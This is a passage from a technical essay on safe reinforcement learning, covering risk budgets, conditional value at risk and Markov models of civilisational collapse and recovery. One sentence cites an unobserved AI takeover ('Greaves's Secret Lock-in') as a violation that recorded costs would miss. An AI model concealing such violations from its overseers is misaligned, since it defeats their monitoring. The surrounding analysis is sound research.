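As the learner collects data, it replaces d with a deliberately high estimate of the new policy's cost, which lets it use the safe policy less often. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs stays within the budget. The performance gap between its final policy and the best safe policy shrinks like 1/√T, but the bound on that gap also contains the factor d²/(b − γ)². Halving the slack, b − γ, multiplies this factor by four, so the learner needs 16 times as many episodes to reach the same bound.

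*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for environments with too many states to list, provided that they have a simple linear structure. The agent runs the known safe policy whenever its data leave too much doubt about that policy's safety. These runs let the agent show that mixtures of the safe policy and other policies are safe too. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

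A learner can even avoid violations with certainty if the constraint changes slowly and the learner sees all of it after each round. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) assumes that the constraint changes by at most a known amount between rounds. The learner obeys the previous round's constraint with a margin of that size. For example, if the safe distance to the car in front can grow by at most 1 metre per round, a driver who keeps 1 metre more than the previous round's safe distance is always safe. The learner must know a safe first choice, because it has not yet seen any constraint.

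A learner that starts without a safe policy may have to exceed the budget at first. Zuo and colleagues' agent aims for a safety margin that starts large and shrinks slowly enough to cover the errors in its estimates. Li and colleagues' agent can instead search for a safe policy in a preliminary phase. Its total violation is then at most d times the length of that phase, however long the agent runs afterwards.

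| Result | What the learner needs | Violation | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamoud and colleagues | A safe first choice, slack in every round and slow change | None | Sublinear regret if the changes are small enough |
| Li and colleagues | A known policy with slack, and bounded costs | None, with probability 1 − δ | Final gap shrinks like 1/√T |
| Kitamura and colleagues | A known policy with slack, and linear structure | None, with high probability | Regret grows like √T, divided by the slack |
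| Zuo and colleagues | Some policy has slack, but the learner need not know which | Nearly constant | Regret grows like T^(5/6) |
| Stradi and colleagues | Some policy meets the constraint, perhaps with no slack | Grows like √T | Regret grows like √T |

Even when the total is constant, much of it can arise before the agent knows which actions are dangerous. In version B, a single fall during that period would be permanent unless somebody reset the environment.

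### Why the episodes have to restart

In Stradi and colleagues' model, the agent starts every episode in the same state. Suppose the agent in version B uses its budget to play Bold five times in each of 1,000 episodes. Its risk is 4.9% per episode, so we should expect about 49 permanent falls. More than one is possible only if something restores the agent between episodes, such as an engineer who replaces a wrecked robot, so each fall is irreversible only within its episode.

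Without resets, the first fall would come after about 20 episodes on average, and the agent would then stay fallen. It could not fall again, so later episodes would add no falls to the count. Over 1,000 episodes, the average would be about 0.001 falls per episode, far below the budget of 0.05. The constraint would therefore seem to be working well, even though the agent had spent almost all of the episodes fallen.

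If the modeller treated the agent's whole life as a single episode, a budget of 0.05 would limit the lifetime risk of a fall to 5%, whether the agent lived for 100 periods or 100,000. But guarantees that improve with the number of episodes are of little use for an agent that has only one.

### A budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive budget makes sense for battery use or wear and tear, but not for catastrophic failure, which has no meaningful "acceptable" amount. They also object that using a positive budget confuses what the designer wants with a setting of the training algorithm. In Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, researchers use positive budgets such as 25.

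Costs are never negative, so the expected cost can be zero only if the agent has zero probability of incurring any cost. Wagner and colleagues can therefore adapt standard methods for expected costs to the requirement that the agent never enter an unsafe state.

Each update has to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, because an agent trained to reduce its cost as fast as possible may learn to avoid a place altogether instead of learning the safe action there. In a finite MDP where zero cost is possible, an idealised version of this method provably converges to zero cost and the highest reward compatible with it.

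But a zero budget also removes the slack that other methods use to learn safely. No policy can have a cost below zero, so in Li and colleagues' formula b and γ are both 0 and ψ is 1. The agent must therefore always use the safe policy and can never try a new one.

Liu and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy with zero violation is proportional to 1/ζ², where ζ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the budget. With 100 periods per episode and a ζ of 0.05, the bound is about four million times higher than when the final policy may exceed the budget slightly. Because ζ can't be larger than the budget, the bound is infinite when the budget is zero.

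Wagner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent trains in a simulation or another controlled environment, where violations do no lasting harm. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that might bump into a wall, but much harder to justify for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can check whether the simulation represents it correctly.

### When no policy meets the limit

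If Cautious again carries a 0.1% risk of a permanent fall per period, even an agent that always plays it has a 9.5% risk over 100 periods. No policy can then meet a budget of 0.05, so the constrained problem has no solution. The constraint rules out always playing Cautious just as it rules out always playing Bold, which has a 63% risk.

The modeller could raise the budget to match Cautious's risk of about 9.52%. Cautious would then meet the constraint with no slack, so Stradi and colleagues' guarantee could still apply, but guarantees that require slack could not. A budget of 10% would leave less than half a percentage point of slack, making the factor 1/ζ² in Liu and colleagues' bound larger than 40,000.

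Another option is to add a rule for cases where no policy meets the limit. If no policy has zero cost, Wagner and colleagues' idealised method converges to the lowest possible cost, and then to the highest reward compatible with it. This is a form of lexical priority. Mestres and colleagues' algorithm updates its policy in small steps. If no step satisfies the condition meant to keep the policy safe, the algorithm changes the policy in the direction that most reduces the estimated violation, regardless of the task.

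Minimising risk within an episode can also rule out the best long-run course. Moving to a state with no hazard over ten periods, at a risk of 1% per period, carries a total risk of 9.56%, slightly more than 100 periods of Cautious. An agent with a risk budget of 9.53% can therefore choose Cautious but not the transition, even though only the transition gives it any chance of surviving forever.

### What the limit leaves out

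None of the seven constraints in Wachi and colleagues' survey depends on whether the agent can recover from a violation. The survey mentions Moldovan and Abbeel's return requirement separately. If the modeller gives each fall a cost of 1, a budget of zero forbids Bold in versions A, B and C for the same reason. The versions may still differ in reward, but the constraint applies before the agent compares rewards.

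A strict constraint also gives no guidance to an agent that has already broken it. Castellano and colleagues represent safety by a function that is 0 if the agent is sure to stay within its damage budget and minus infinity otherwise. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, the function is minus infinity for every action. If the agent in version A could choose between a quick and a slow recovery, only the reward would favor the quick one.

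The constraint also does not weigh a permitted risk against its benefit. Suppose Bold earned only 1.001 in version B, compared with 1 for Cautious. With a budget of 0.05, the agent would still play Bold in the last period, accepting a 1% risk of a permanent fall for an extra 0.001 in reward. It would do so because a fall at that point would not reduce its reward within the episode, and the constraint permits the risk.

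The probability δ adds another risk. If Li and colleagues' agent has a budget of 0.05 and δ is also 5%, its chance of falling in a given episode could be almost 10%. The modeller can reduce δ with little extra data, because the amount needed typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In Mestres and colleagues' theory, for example, the guarantee may fail with some small probability at each update, and these probabilities add up. If each is 0.1%, the guarantee is worthless after 1,000 updates. Reducing each to 0.005% limits the total over those 1,000 updates to 5% and requires at most about 36% more simulated episodes per update.

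But the theory does not determine whether δ should be one in a thousand or one in a billion. It also accounts only for the chance of being misled by random data. A violation that nobody observes, such as the takeover in Greaves's Secret Lock-in, would never appear in the recorded costs, however small δ was.

The main argument for a hard limit is that the modeller does not have to put a value on catastrophe. People may agree that a 5% risk is the most they will accept even if they disagree about how bad the outcome would be. However, a limit still implies such a value. In version B, where the risk budget is 0.05, a sixth play of Bold would add 0.43 to the expected reward and 0.95 percentage points to the risk of a fall. The limit therefore makes the agent give up about 45 units of reward for each expected fall avoided. An unconstrained agent with a penalty of 45 for falling would choose the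 same five plays of Bold.

The penalty and the limit lead to different behaviour when the rewards change. If Bold earned 2 instead of 1.5, the agent with the penalty would play Bold 44 times per episode, and its risk would rise from 4.9% to 36%. The agent with the limit would still play it five times, and the implied penalty for a fall would rise to about 95 units. A limit is therefore safer if the modeller is surer about the acceptable risk than about the value of what the agent could lose. But someone who has no idea how bad a catastrophe would be also has little basis for choosing between a limit of 5% and one of 0.05%.

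## Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores a policy by its average result in the worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 5%. The modeller chooses the fraction but doesn't have to declare any state a failure or set a budget for harm. Banking regulators have adopted CVaR as a standard measure of risk, and researchers use it to train cautious agents.

### The average beyond a quantile

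CVaR builds on an older measure, value at risk (VaR). Let Z be the return, meaning the total reward over the horizon, and let α be the size of the tail, such as 5%. VaR is the highest number that Z falls below with probability at most α.

Suppose the agent in the running example plays Bold in the first of 100 periods and Cautious in the rest, without discounting. In version B, where a fall is permanent, it earns 100.5 with probability 99% and 1.5 with probability 1%. Only 1% of runs end below 100.5, so the 5% VaR is 100.5, the same as if Bold were safe. The VaR would still be 100.5 if a fall reduced the agent's total by a million. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that VaR limits the frequency of failure but gives no information about its severity.

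CVaR averages everything in the tail. One fifth of the worst 5% of runs in version B are falls, and the others earn 100.5:

(0.01 × 1.5 + 0.04 × 100.5) / 0.05 = 80.7

The expected return is 99.5, and an agent that always plays Cautious earns 100 for certain. In version A, where a fall lasts ten periods on average, runs with a fall earn 90.5 on average, and the 5% CVaR is 98.5.

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes below VaR. That works for continuous distributions, but here it would give 1.5, because only the falls lie below 100.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to calculate VaR and optimise CVaR together, and they extended it to discrete outcomes in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). For returns, their formula is

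CVaR_α(Z) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − Z, 0)] / α }

Here z is a benchmark, and the formula subtracts from z the average shortfall below it, divided by α. With z = 100.5, the average shortfall in version B is 0.99. Dividing by 0.05 gives 19.8, and subtracting that from 100.5 leaves 80.7. Benchmarks of 100 and 101 give lower values, 80.3 and 71.2. The VaR is always among the benchmarks that give the highest value, so one calculation yields both measures.

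### An adversary with a budget

CVaR is also the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities within a limit. The adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor from 0 to 1/α, provided the new probabilities add up to 1. With a 5% tail, the largest factor is 20, so the adversary raises the chance of a fall in version B from 1% to 20%. The expected return becomes 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 100.5, which is again 80.7.

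*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this reading to MDPs. At every step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any path can be at most 1/α. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore has some protection against errors in its model. In version B, a 5% tail allows for the true chance of a fall being as high as 20% when the modeller put it at 1%.

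This protection covers only catastrophes that the model already contains. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that multiplying probabilities affects only events with nonzero probability. Shrinking the tail therefore won't add a catastrophe that the modeller left out.

### Why economists call it coherent

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, which Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, state for costs:

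- Monotonicity: a gamble that costs at least as much as another in every case is at least as risky.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Convexity: dividing a stake between two gambles is never riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose two independent ventures each have a 4% chance of losing 100. At a 5% tail, each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so together they have a VaR of 100, and the measure penalises an investor for holding both. CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is 80 for each venture and 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, show that the CVaR of a combination never exceeds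 the sum of the separate CVaRs.

Every coherent risk measure can also be written as the worst expected value over some set of reweighted probabilities, so each measure corresponds to an adversary who can choose from a different set of probabilities.

These conditions suit an investment portfolio better than a catastrophe. Translation invariance means that a large enough sure gain can offset any finite loss. In version B, the 5% CVaR of Bold would equal that of Cautious if Bold yielded 20.8 instead of 1.5. An agent that maximised expected return would need only 1.99. Under CVaR, a permanent fall therefore takes a larger gain to offset, but it can still be offset. Positive homogeneity is also awkward because it makes losing everything exactly twice as risky as losing half, even if recovery is possible only after losing half. The modeller would have to build that difference into the rewards.

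### When catastrophe fills the tail

How CVaR treats the three versions depends heavily on the size of the tail. The table assumes one period of Bold and 99 of Cautious.

| Tail | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected return) | 100.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 5% | 98.5 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| 1% | 90.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 83.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the chance p of a fall in version B is smaller than the tail probability α, the CVaR is 100.5 − 99p/α. With a 5% tail, each additional percentage point of risk lowers the CVaR by 19.8. Once p reaches α, every run in the tail contains a fall, and the CVaR stays at 1.5 however much further p rises, because the adversary has already made the fall certain and can do nothing worse. With a 0.5% tail, for example, the CVaR is 1.5 whether Bold causes a fall with probability 1% or 50%.

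Shrinking the tail to make an agent more careful about catastrophe can make it less careful. Suppose the agent must choose between Bold and an action that gives a reward of 1.6 but has a 50% chance of causing a permanent fall. At a tail of 0.5%, the second action scores 1.6 and Bold scores 1.5, so the agent chooses the second action and accepts 49 percentage points more risk for 0.1 more reward.

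Over many periods, the timing of the fall still matters, because an agent that falls later has earned more. Suppose Cautious has a 0.1% chance of a permanent fall in each period. Always playing it leads to a fall in 9.5% of runs over 100 periods, so the worst 5% of runs all include a fall. The CVaR is 25.9, compared with 4.6 for always playing Bold, so the agent still prefers Cautious.

However, the tail contains only runs that fall within the first 52 periods, so the agent's later actions cannot lower its score. A policy that plays Cautious for 52 periods and then deliberately enters the permanent fall also has a CVaR of 25.9.

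Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing whichever of them has the highest expected return. That would rule out the deliberate fall. Another remedy is to score a policy by a weighted sum of its expected return and CVaR. Either way, the expected return supplies the information about probability that CVaR discards.

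### Worst cases and infinite means

As the tail shrinks to zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome that has any probability. In version A, there is about a three in ten million chance that an agent stays down for all 99 remaining periods, so the worst case is 1.5, the same as for a permanent fall. The difference between B and C has already disappeared at a tail of 0.5%, because only the worst half of the falls count and none of them includes the lucky return that is possible in C.

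The worst case is also hard to estimate. *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, scores each possible command by simulating what might follow. If the score depended only on the worst simulation, one extreme or noisy run could decide it, so the method averages the worst fraction of runs instead.

Averaging doesn't help if the catastrophe never appears in the simulations. In version B, 100 simulated runs have a 37% chance of containing no fall, and the estimated CVaR is then 100.5 at any tail size. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest simulated losses and extrapolates from it. This can help where extreme losses are larger versions of ordinary ones, but if no run contains a permanent fall, there is no data on such falls to fit the curve to.

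The extrapolation also requires the tail index, which measures how slowly losses become rarer as they get larger, to be below 1. Far out in the tail, CVaR is about twice VaR if the index is 0.5 and about ten times VaR if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the average loss is infinite, and so is CVaR at every tail size. The distribution that illustrated Liaw and Plaut's first theorem (2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on) has an infinite CVaR, although its 5% VaR is only 32. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that an infinite CVaR is hard to interpret as the reserve a bank should hold.

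### A plan the agent later abandons

The calculations so far use static CVaR, which the modeller applies once, at the start, to the total return. An agent that reconsiders its plan along the way may reach a different answer. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) illustrates this with a 10% tail.

The agent takes an action that pays 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to a second choice. There, a safe option pays 0, and a gamble pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. Seen from the start, planning to gamble gives a 1% chance of −2, a 9% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 2. The worst 10% of these outcomes average

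(0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7

Planning to take the safe option gives a lower CVaR, 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second choice and again considers the worst 10% of what can follow, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the safe option has a CVaR of 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the safe option.

Suppose a decision-maker uses conditional value at risk to average the worst 10% of outcomes, and faces a second choice only in that worst 10%. At the start, the measure averages all the outcomes that could follow the second choice. Once the decision-maker reaches that choice, the measure averages only the worst 10% of those outcomes, so the preferred option can change. Researchers call such preferences time-inconsistent. A time-consistent measure never ranks prospect A as riskier than prospect B today if it is certain to rank A as no riskier than B tomorrow.

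Gagne and Dayan distinguish three ways to use CVaR over time:

- Static (or precommitted) CVaR holds the agent to its original plan. It can do so by adjusting the tail as events unfold, here from 10% to 100% at the second choice.
- Fixed CVaR applies the original tail again at every step to the return still to come, which causes the inconsistency.
- Nested CVaR scores the last step first, and then treats that score as an outcome when it scores the step before.

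A simulated grid shows how the static, fixed and nested agents differ. Each agent starts in the top left corner and earns 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom into lava. Moving right is twice as likely to make it slip down a row. With a tail of 18%, the static agent heads right from every square, even from the bottom row beside the lava, although it would have headed left if it had started there. The fixed agent starts right but turns back if it slips. The nested agent immediately leaves on the left. At much higher or lower tails, the three behave more alike.

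The static agent's behaviour near the lava is troubling if a fall is irreversible. After bad luck, the agent is already in the tail, where it has to improve an average, so it takes risks that it would refuse from a fresh start. After good luck, it takes fewer risks. In a second grid in Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), the static agent took a riskier route past the lava early on and kept further away once it had survived.

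### How nesting compounds risk

Nested CVaR avoids abandoned plans by scoring one step at a time:

r₁ + CVaR(r₂ + CVaR(r₃ + …))

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has this recursive form. But time consistency alone restricts behaviour very little. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that a modeller can construct nested measures that make any policy time-consistent, provided no other policy uniformly beats it. Time consistency therefore meaningfully restricts behaviour only if the modeller fixes the measure before seeing the policy.

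The adversary gets a new budget at every step. With a 5% tail, it can multiply a 1% hazard by 20, so the agent plans as if the hazard were 20% per step. The agent estimates its chance of surviving ten steps as 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, when the real chance is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Gagne and Dayan give the general rule that a hazard h becomes h/α when the tail α is larger than h. Otherwise, the agent treats failure in the next step as certain.

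Nested conditional value at risk works like heavier discounting. If the discount factor γ = 0.99 represents a 1% chance each period that everything stops, nesting with a 5% tail lowers γ to 0.8. Rewards then count for less than 5% of the same reward now once they are more than about 13 periods away, compared with about 300 periods without nesting. Giving the hazard more weight therefore leaves the agent giving little weight to the long future that a catastrophe would destroy.

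Nesting can let a very unlikely loss determine what the agent does. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a path that leads to a loss of 5 with probability one in 10,000. The larger loss happens only if four steps occur in turn, each with a 10% chance. Since the tail is also 10%, the nested score is the same as if all four were certain.

Nested CVaR also compounds the chance that recovery will fail. A fallen agent in version A has a 90% chance of staying down for another period. Those cases fill the whole 5% tail, so the nested score is calculated as if the agent never gets up. Bold followed by caution therefore scores 80.7 in versions A, B and C. A chance of recovery changes the score only if it exceeds 95% in a single period.

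The nested score depends on how finely the modeller divides time. Suppose a fallen agent has a 99% chance of recovering within a year. In a model with yearly periods, the chance of recovery within the worst 5% of outcomes is 80%. In a model with monthly periods, the same 99% is equivalent to a 32% chance each month. The worst 5% of outcomes in each month then include no recovery, so the nested score treats the fall as permanent.

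In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012) report that managers they spoke to found compounded measures "overly conservative". They also show that nesting does not always increase the estimated risk. Suppose an agent receives a prize of 1 only if it survives ten steps, each with a 1% hazard. The nested 5% CVaR of this prospect is 0.11, but the static CVaR is 0, because 9.6% of runs fail, more than enough to fill the 5% tail. The static adversary has one budget for the whole path but can save it for later steps.

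Nested scores are also harder to explain. A static CVaR of 80.7 means that the worst 5% of runs average 80.7, but a nested CVaR has no such simple description once several steps involve chance, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) warns.

### Searching for the best static policy

The static measure is easier to interpret but harder to optimise. With static CVaR, the best action in a state depends on how the agent got there, as in the case of the abandoned plan. An ordinary MDP does not have this dependence, so it can be solved backwards from the end.

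Chow and colleagues proposed restoring the backward method by including the current tail in the state. After each step, the method multiplies the tail by the factor that the adversary applied to that step. They claimed that a single calculation then finds the best policy for every starting tail, and many later algorithms relied on this claim.

In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) constructed a small MDP in which the dynamic programming decomposition of conditional value at risk returns an inferior policy, however finely it discretizes the risk level. The method does correctly evaluate a policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level.

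Godbout and Durand explain the failure with the same MDP. The agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and has a real choice only in the first. With a starting tail of 50%, the method assumes the adversary doesn't change the probabilities, so the tail is still 50% when the agent chooses. But under the resulting policy, the worst half of runs all pass through the first state, so the tail there should be 100%. At 100% the policy prescribes a different action, so no assignment of tails is consistent with both the policy and its worst cases.

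They prove that the value calculated this way is never lower than the policy's true CVaR and sometimes higher. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is.

A second result limits what any such method could achieve. In the same MDP, agents with starting tails of 25%, 50% and 75% can all arrive in the first state with a current tail of 50%, yet each needs a different action there. No single policy based only on the state and the current tail can be best for all three. Godbout and Durand, who consider deterministic policies and finite horizons, recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. An older approach tracks the reward earned so far instead of the tail, which avoids the error but requires a much larger set of states.

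### Permanent and temporary losses with the same total

Static CVaR depends only on the probability of each total return, a property that Iancu and colleagues call law-invariance. It does not reflect the order of events or the agent's final state. If a single loss of 99 again replaces the permanent fall in version B, the static CVaR over 100 periods is the same in both cases at every tail size, although the agent with the single loss ends in Normal and the agent with the permanent fall can never return there.

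Permanence therefore affects the CVaR only through the reward it removes within the horizon. In version B, playing Bold once lowers the 5% CVaR by 19 over 100 periods and by 199 over 1,000 periods, compared with always playing Cautious. In version A, it lowers the CVaR by 1.5 over either horizon.

Replacing the total return with long-run performance does not solve the problem. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (Xia and Glynn, 2022) applies CVaR to the reward in a typical period far in the future. It assumes that the system is ergodic under every policy, which rules out versions B and C.

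A defender of CVaR can reply that it leaves nothing out if the return measures everything of value. Two histories with the same total are then equally good by definition, and a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one only because it usually removes more. Greaves's expected-value definition treats permanence the same way until she adds it as a separate requirement. The single loss of 99 and the permanent fall give the same return only because the count stops at 100 periods. Over 1,000 periods, the agent that stays in Normal earns 901.5, while the agent that falls permanently still earns 1.5.

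This is a good reply to the objection about permanence if the modeller can set a long enough horizon and define rewards broadly enough to include what a catastrophe would destroy. It does not help when the catastrophe is more likely than the tail is wide. Even if the returns measure value perfectly, conditional value at risk over the worst 0.5% of outcomes is the same whether the chance of losing the whole future is 1% or 50%, because that loss fills the tail in both cases.

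## Markov models of collapse and recovery

Researchers have also used this mathematics to model humanity's future, mostly with Markov chains, which are MDPs without the choices. To study a policy, the modeller changes one of the probabilities and compares the results. The models differ mainly in which states humanity can leave.

### Every risk an absorbing state

Actuaries model patients who move back and forth between Healthy and Sick until they reach an absorbing state, Dead. The essay *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* adapts this model to humanity but leaves out the equivalent of Sick. Humanity starts in one ordinary state, and eleven risks lead from it to eleven absorbing states.

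Because time is continuous in the model, each risk has an intensity, which is its probability per unit of time over a very short interval. The essay converts Ord's estimates for the next century from *The Precipice*, such as 10% for unaligned AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, into intensities. For demonstration only, it also assumes how each intensity changes over time. Asteroid risk stays constant, the risk from nuclear war peaks around 2050, and the risk from climate change doubles every ten years.

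If qᵢ is the chance that risk i would strike within the century if there were no other risks, the total is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q₁₁) = 17.8%

This total is less than the sum of the eleven estimates because only one catastrophe can end each run. Eliminating nuclear war lowers the total by only 0.08 percentage points because some of the runs it would have ended now end in another way. Climate change has the same estimate as nuclear war, but nuclear war is slightly more likely to occur first because more of its risk comes early.

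The model does not show how humanity might recover from a disaster. Ord's 0.1% is the chance of an *existential* catastrophe through nuclear war, so it already excludes wars from which he expected civilisation to recover. The author suggests adding "elevated states", such as 3°C of warming, which are not existential catastrophes but make one more likely. These would have the same role as the Sick state in the patient model.

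### Collapse with a way back

Sasha Cooper builds three models around such intermediate states in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*. Cooper argues that we should ask whether humanity ever reaches a secure state, however many collapses happen on the way. Asking only whether civilisation would recover from a collapse is not enough, in Cooper's view, because a recovered civilisation would face the same dangers again.

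The simplest of the three, the cyclical model, has seven states:

- Extinction, which is absorbing.
- Survival, the struggle in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe.
- Preindustrial, with technology from before the industrial revolution.
- Industrial, with modern industry but no weapons that could bring civilisation down.
- Perils, where such weapons exist but self-sustaining colonies do not.
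- Multiplanetary, with at least two self-sustaining settlements.
- Interstellar, with colonies in at least two star systems, which Cooper treats as secure and therefore absorbing.

In *Update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Cooper widened the last state to include security gained in some other way.

Cooper treats permanent stagnation as one of the ways humanity fails to become interstellar before something kills it, rather than as a separate state. Slow recovery is dangerous in this model because it leaves more time for another hazard to cause extinction. Suppose a collapsed civilisation has a 4% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of going extinct each century. Recovery is then four times as likely to come first, so the civilisation has an 80% chance of eventually recovering. If the chance of recovery per century falls to 2%, the chance of eventually recovering drops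 to 67%, and if it falls to zero, extinction is certain.

### The chance of ever reaching security

The probability of ending in a particular absorbing state is called an absorption probability. To calculate the probability of eventually reaching security, we set it to 1 in the secure state and 0 in extinction. In every other state, it is the average of its values in the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of moving to them.

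The following numbers are invented. From the dangerous period, humanity reaches security with probability 60%, goes extinct with probability 10% and collapses with probability 30%. It recovers from 80% of collapses and starts the dangerous period again, while the other 20% end in extinction. If x is the chance of security from the dangerous period,

x = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × x, so x = 0.6 / 0.76 = 79%

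Just after a collapse, the chance is 80% of that, or 63%.

This assumes that a second attempt is as good as the first. If later attempts instead have a 30% chance of success, a 40% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse, the chance of eventually reaching security from the start of a later attempt is 0.3/0.76, or 39%.

| Chance of reaching security | Later attempts as good as the first | Later attempts worse |
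|---|---|---|
| At the start | 79% | 69% |
| Just after the first collapse | 63% | 32% |
| After recovering from it | 79% | 39% |
| Share of the chance lost in the first collapse | 20% | 55% |

The chance that civilisation recovers from a collapse is 80% in both columns. If nearly all the value of the future depends on reaching security, the collapse in the second column is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%, although humanity usually survives it. Recovery returns humanity to the dangerous period, but its chance of reaching security is then more than two fifths lower than on the first attempt.

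The second column also conflicts with a claim by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He held that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between the first catastrophe and none. In the second column, a collapse lowers the chance of security by 38 percentage points, and going from collapse to extinction lowers it by another 32. In the first column the figures are 16 and 63, which is consistent with Parfit's claim.

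Cooper's *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* provides calculators for making such comparisons with one's own estimates. They calculate the value of each state as V times the chance of security, where V is the enormous value of an interstellar future. In an early example, which Cooper warns against taking too seriously, the chance is 52% today, 23% from a preindustrial state and 28% from a later time of perils. On these figures, a fall to the preindustrial state would be 56% as bad as extinction.

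A preindustrial civilisation has to pass through another time of perils to become interstellar, so the ratio of 23% to 28% implies that it reaches that stage about four times in five. Most of the loss comes after that, because Cooper expects a later time of perils to go much worse than the present one.

### What each collapse uses up

In Cooper's second model, the decay model, the probabilities can depend on how many collapses have already happened. Cooper expects each civilisation to use the resources that are easiest to reach. The first civilisation to rebuild would probably still find usable coal, but later ones might not, and phosphorus reserves might run out around the second or third rebuilding. Other changes could help, since survivors might develop dangerous technologies more cautiously and could reuse some of the metal in old buildings and vehicles.

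How fast the chances decline affects what people should do now. If they fall steeply because resources run out, humanity has only a few attempts, however much time it has. Speeding up recovery then matters less than leaving resources for later attempts, and a nuclear war that destroys materials is worse than a pandemic that kills as many people but leaves the materials intact.

If the chances barely decline, humanity may have hundreds of attempts, and a small lasting harm can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of extinction, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The chance of eventual success is 50%. If pollution or accumulated disease cuts the chance of success per attempt to 0.7%, the chance of eventual success drops to 41%.

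Cooper's third model, the perils-focused model, divides the time of perils into years of technological progress, so it can include setbacks much smaller than a collapse. For example, if the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, an economic depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of collapsing before humanity has settled other planets. If a collapse would lower the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.4%. That loss is small compared with the loss from extinction, but depressions are much more common.

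### Evidence on recovery

*The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* compares the lifespans of past agrarian civilisations with the survival patterns that biologists use for animal populations. The civilisations fit the "Type II" pattern, in which the chance of ending is the same at every age. This supports a central assumption of Markov models, that the future depends only on the present state and not on how long the system has been in it.

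The same record is much weaker evidence about recovery from a global collapse, because when one of these civilisations ended, people elsewhere still had crops, tools and knowledge that the survivors could borrow. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers the objection that no past collapse has been unrecoverable, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. There is also no record of a second time of perils, so there is no historical counterpart to the 30% chance of success in later attempts, the figure that had the largest effect in the example above.

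Research on one transition cannot establish the overall chance of recovery. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez investigated whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to human extinction. Rodriguez makes clear that this leaves out indefinite technological stagnation and permanent dystopia.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates repeated collapse over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Each year civilisation gains some technology and uses up some resources. It collapses if the resources run out or a random hazard strikes. After a fixed delay it starts again with a fraction of its original resources. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, and the share of time civilisation was active ranged from 38% to 100%.

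A future called Living with the Land has the lowest figure because civilisation is dormant for most of the time after its first collapse. Civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse, it is dormant for 100 years and then regains 60 units, which last 24 years.

The fraction of resources recovered and the rate of depletion had the largest effects in most of the futures that collapsed. Blanco and colleagues conclude that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as reducing existential hazards. They suggest seed vaults and stores of essential knowledge as ways to raise the fraction recovered.

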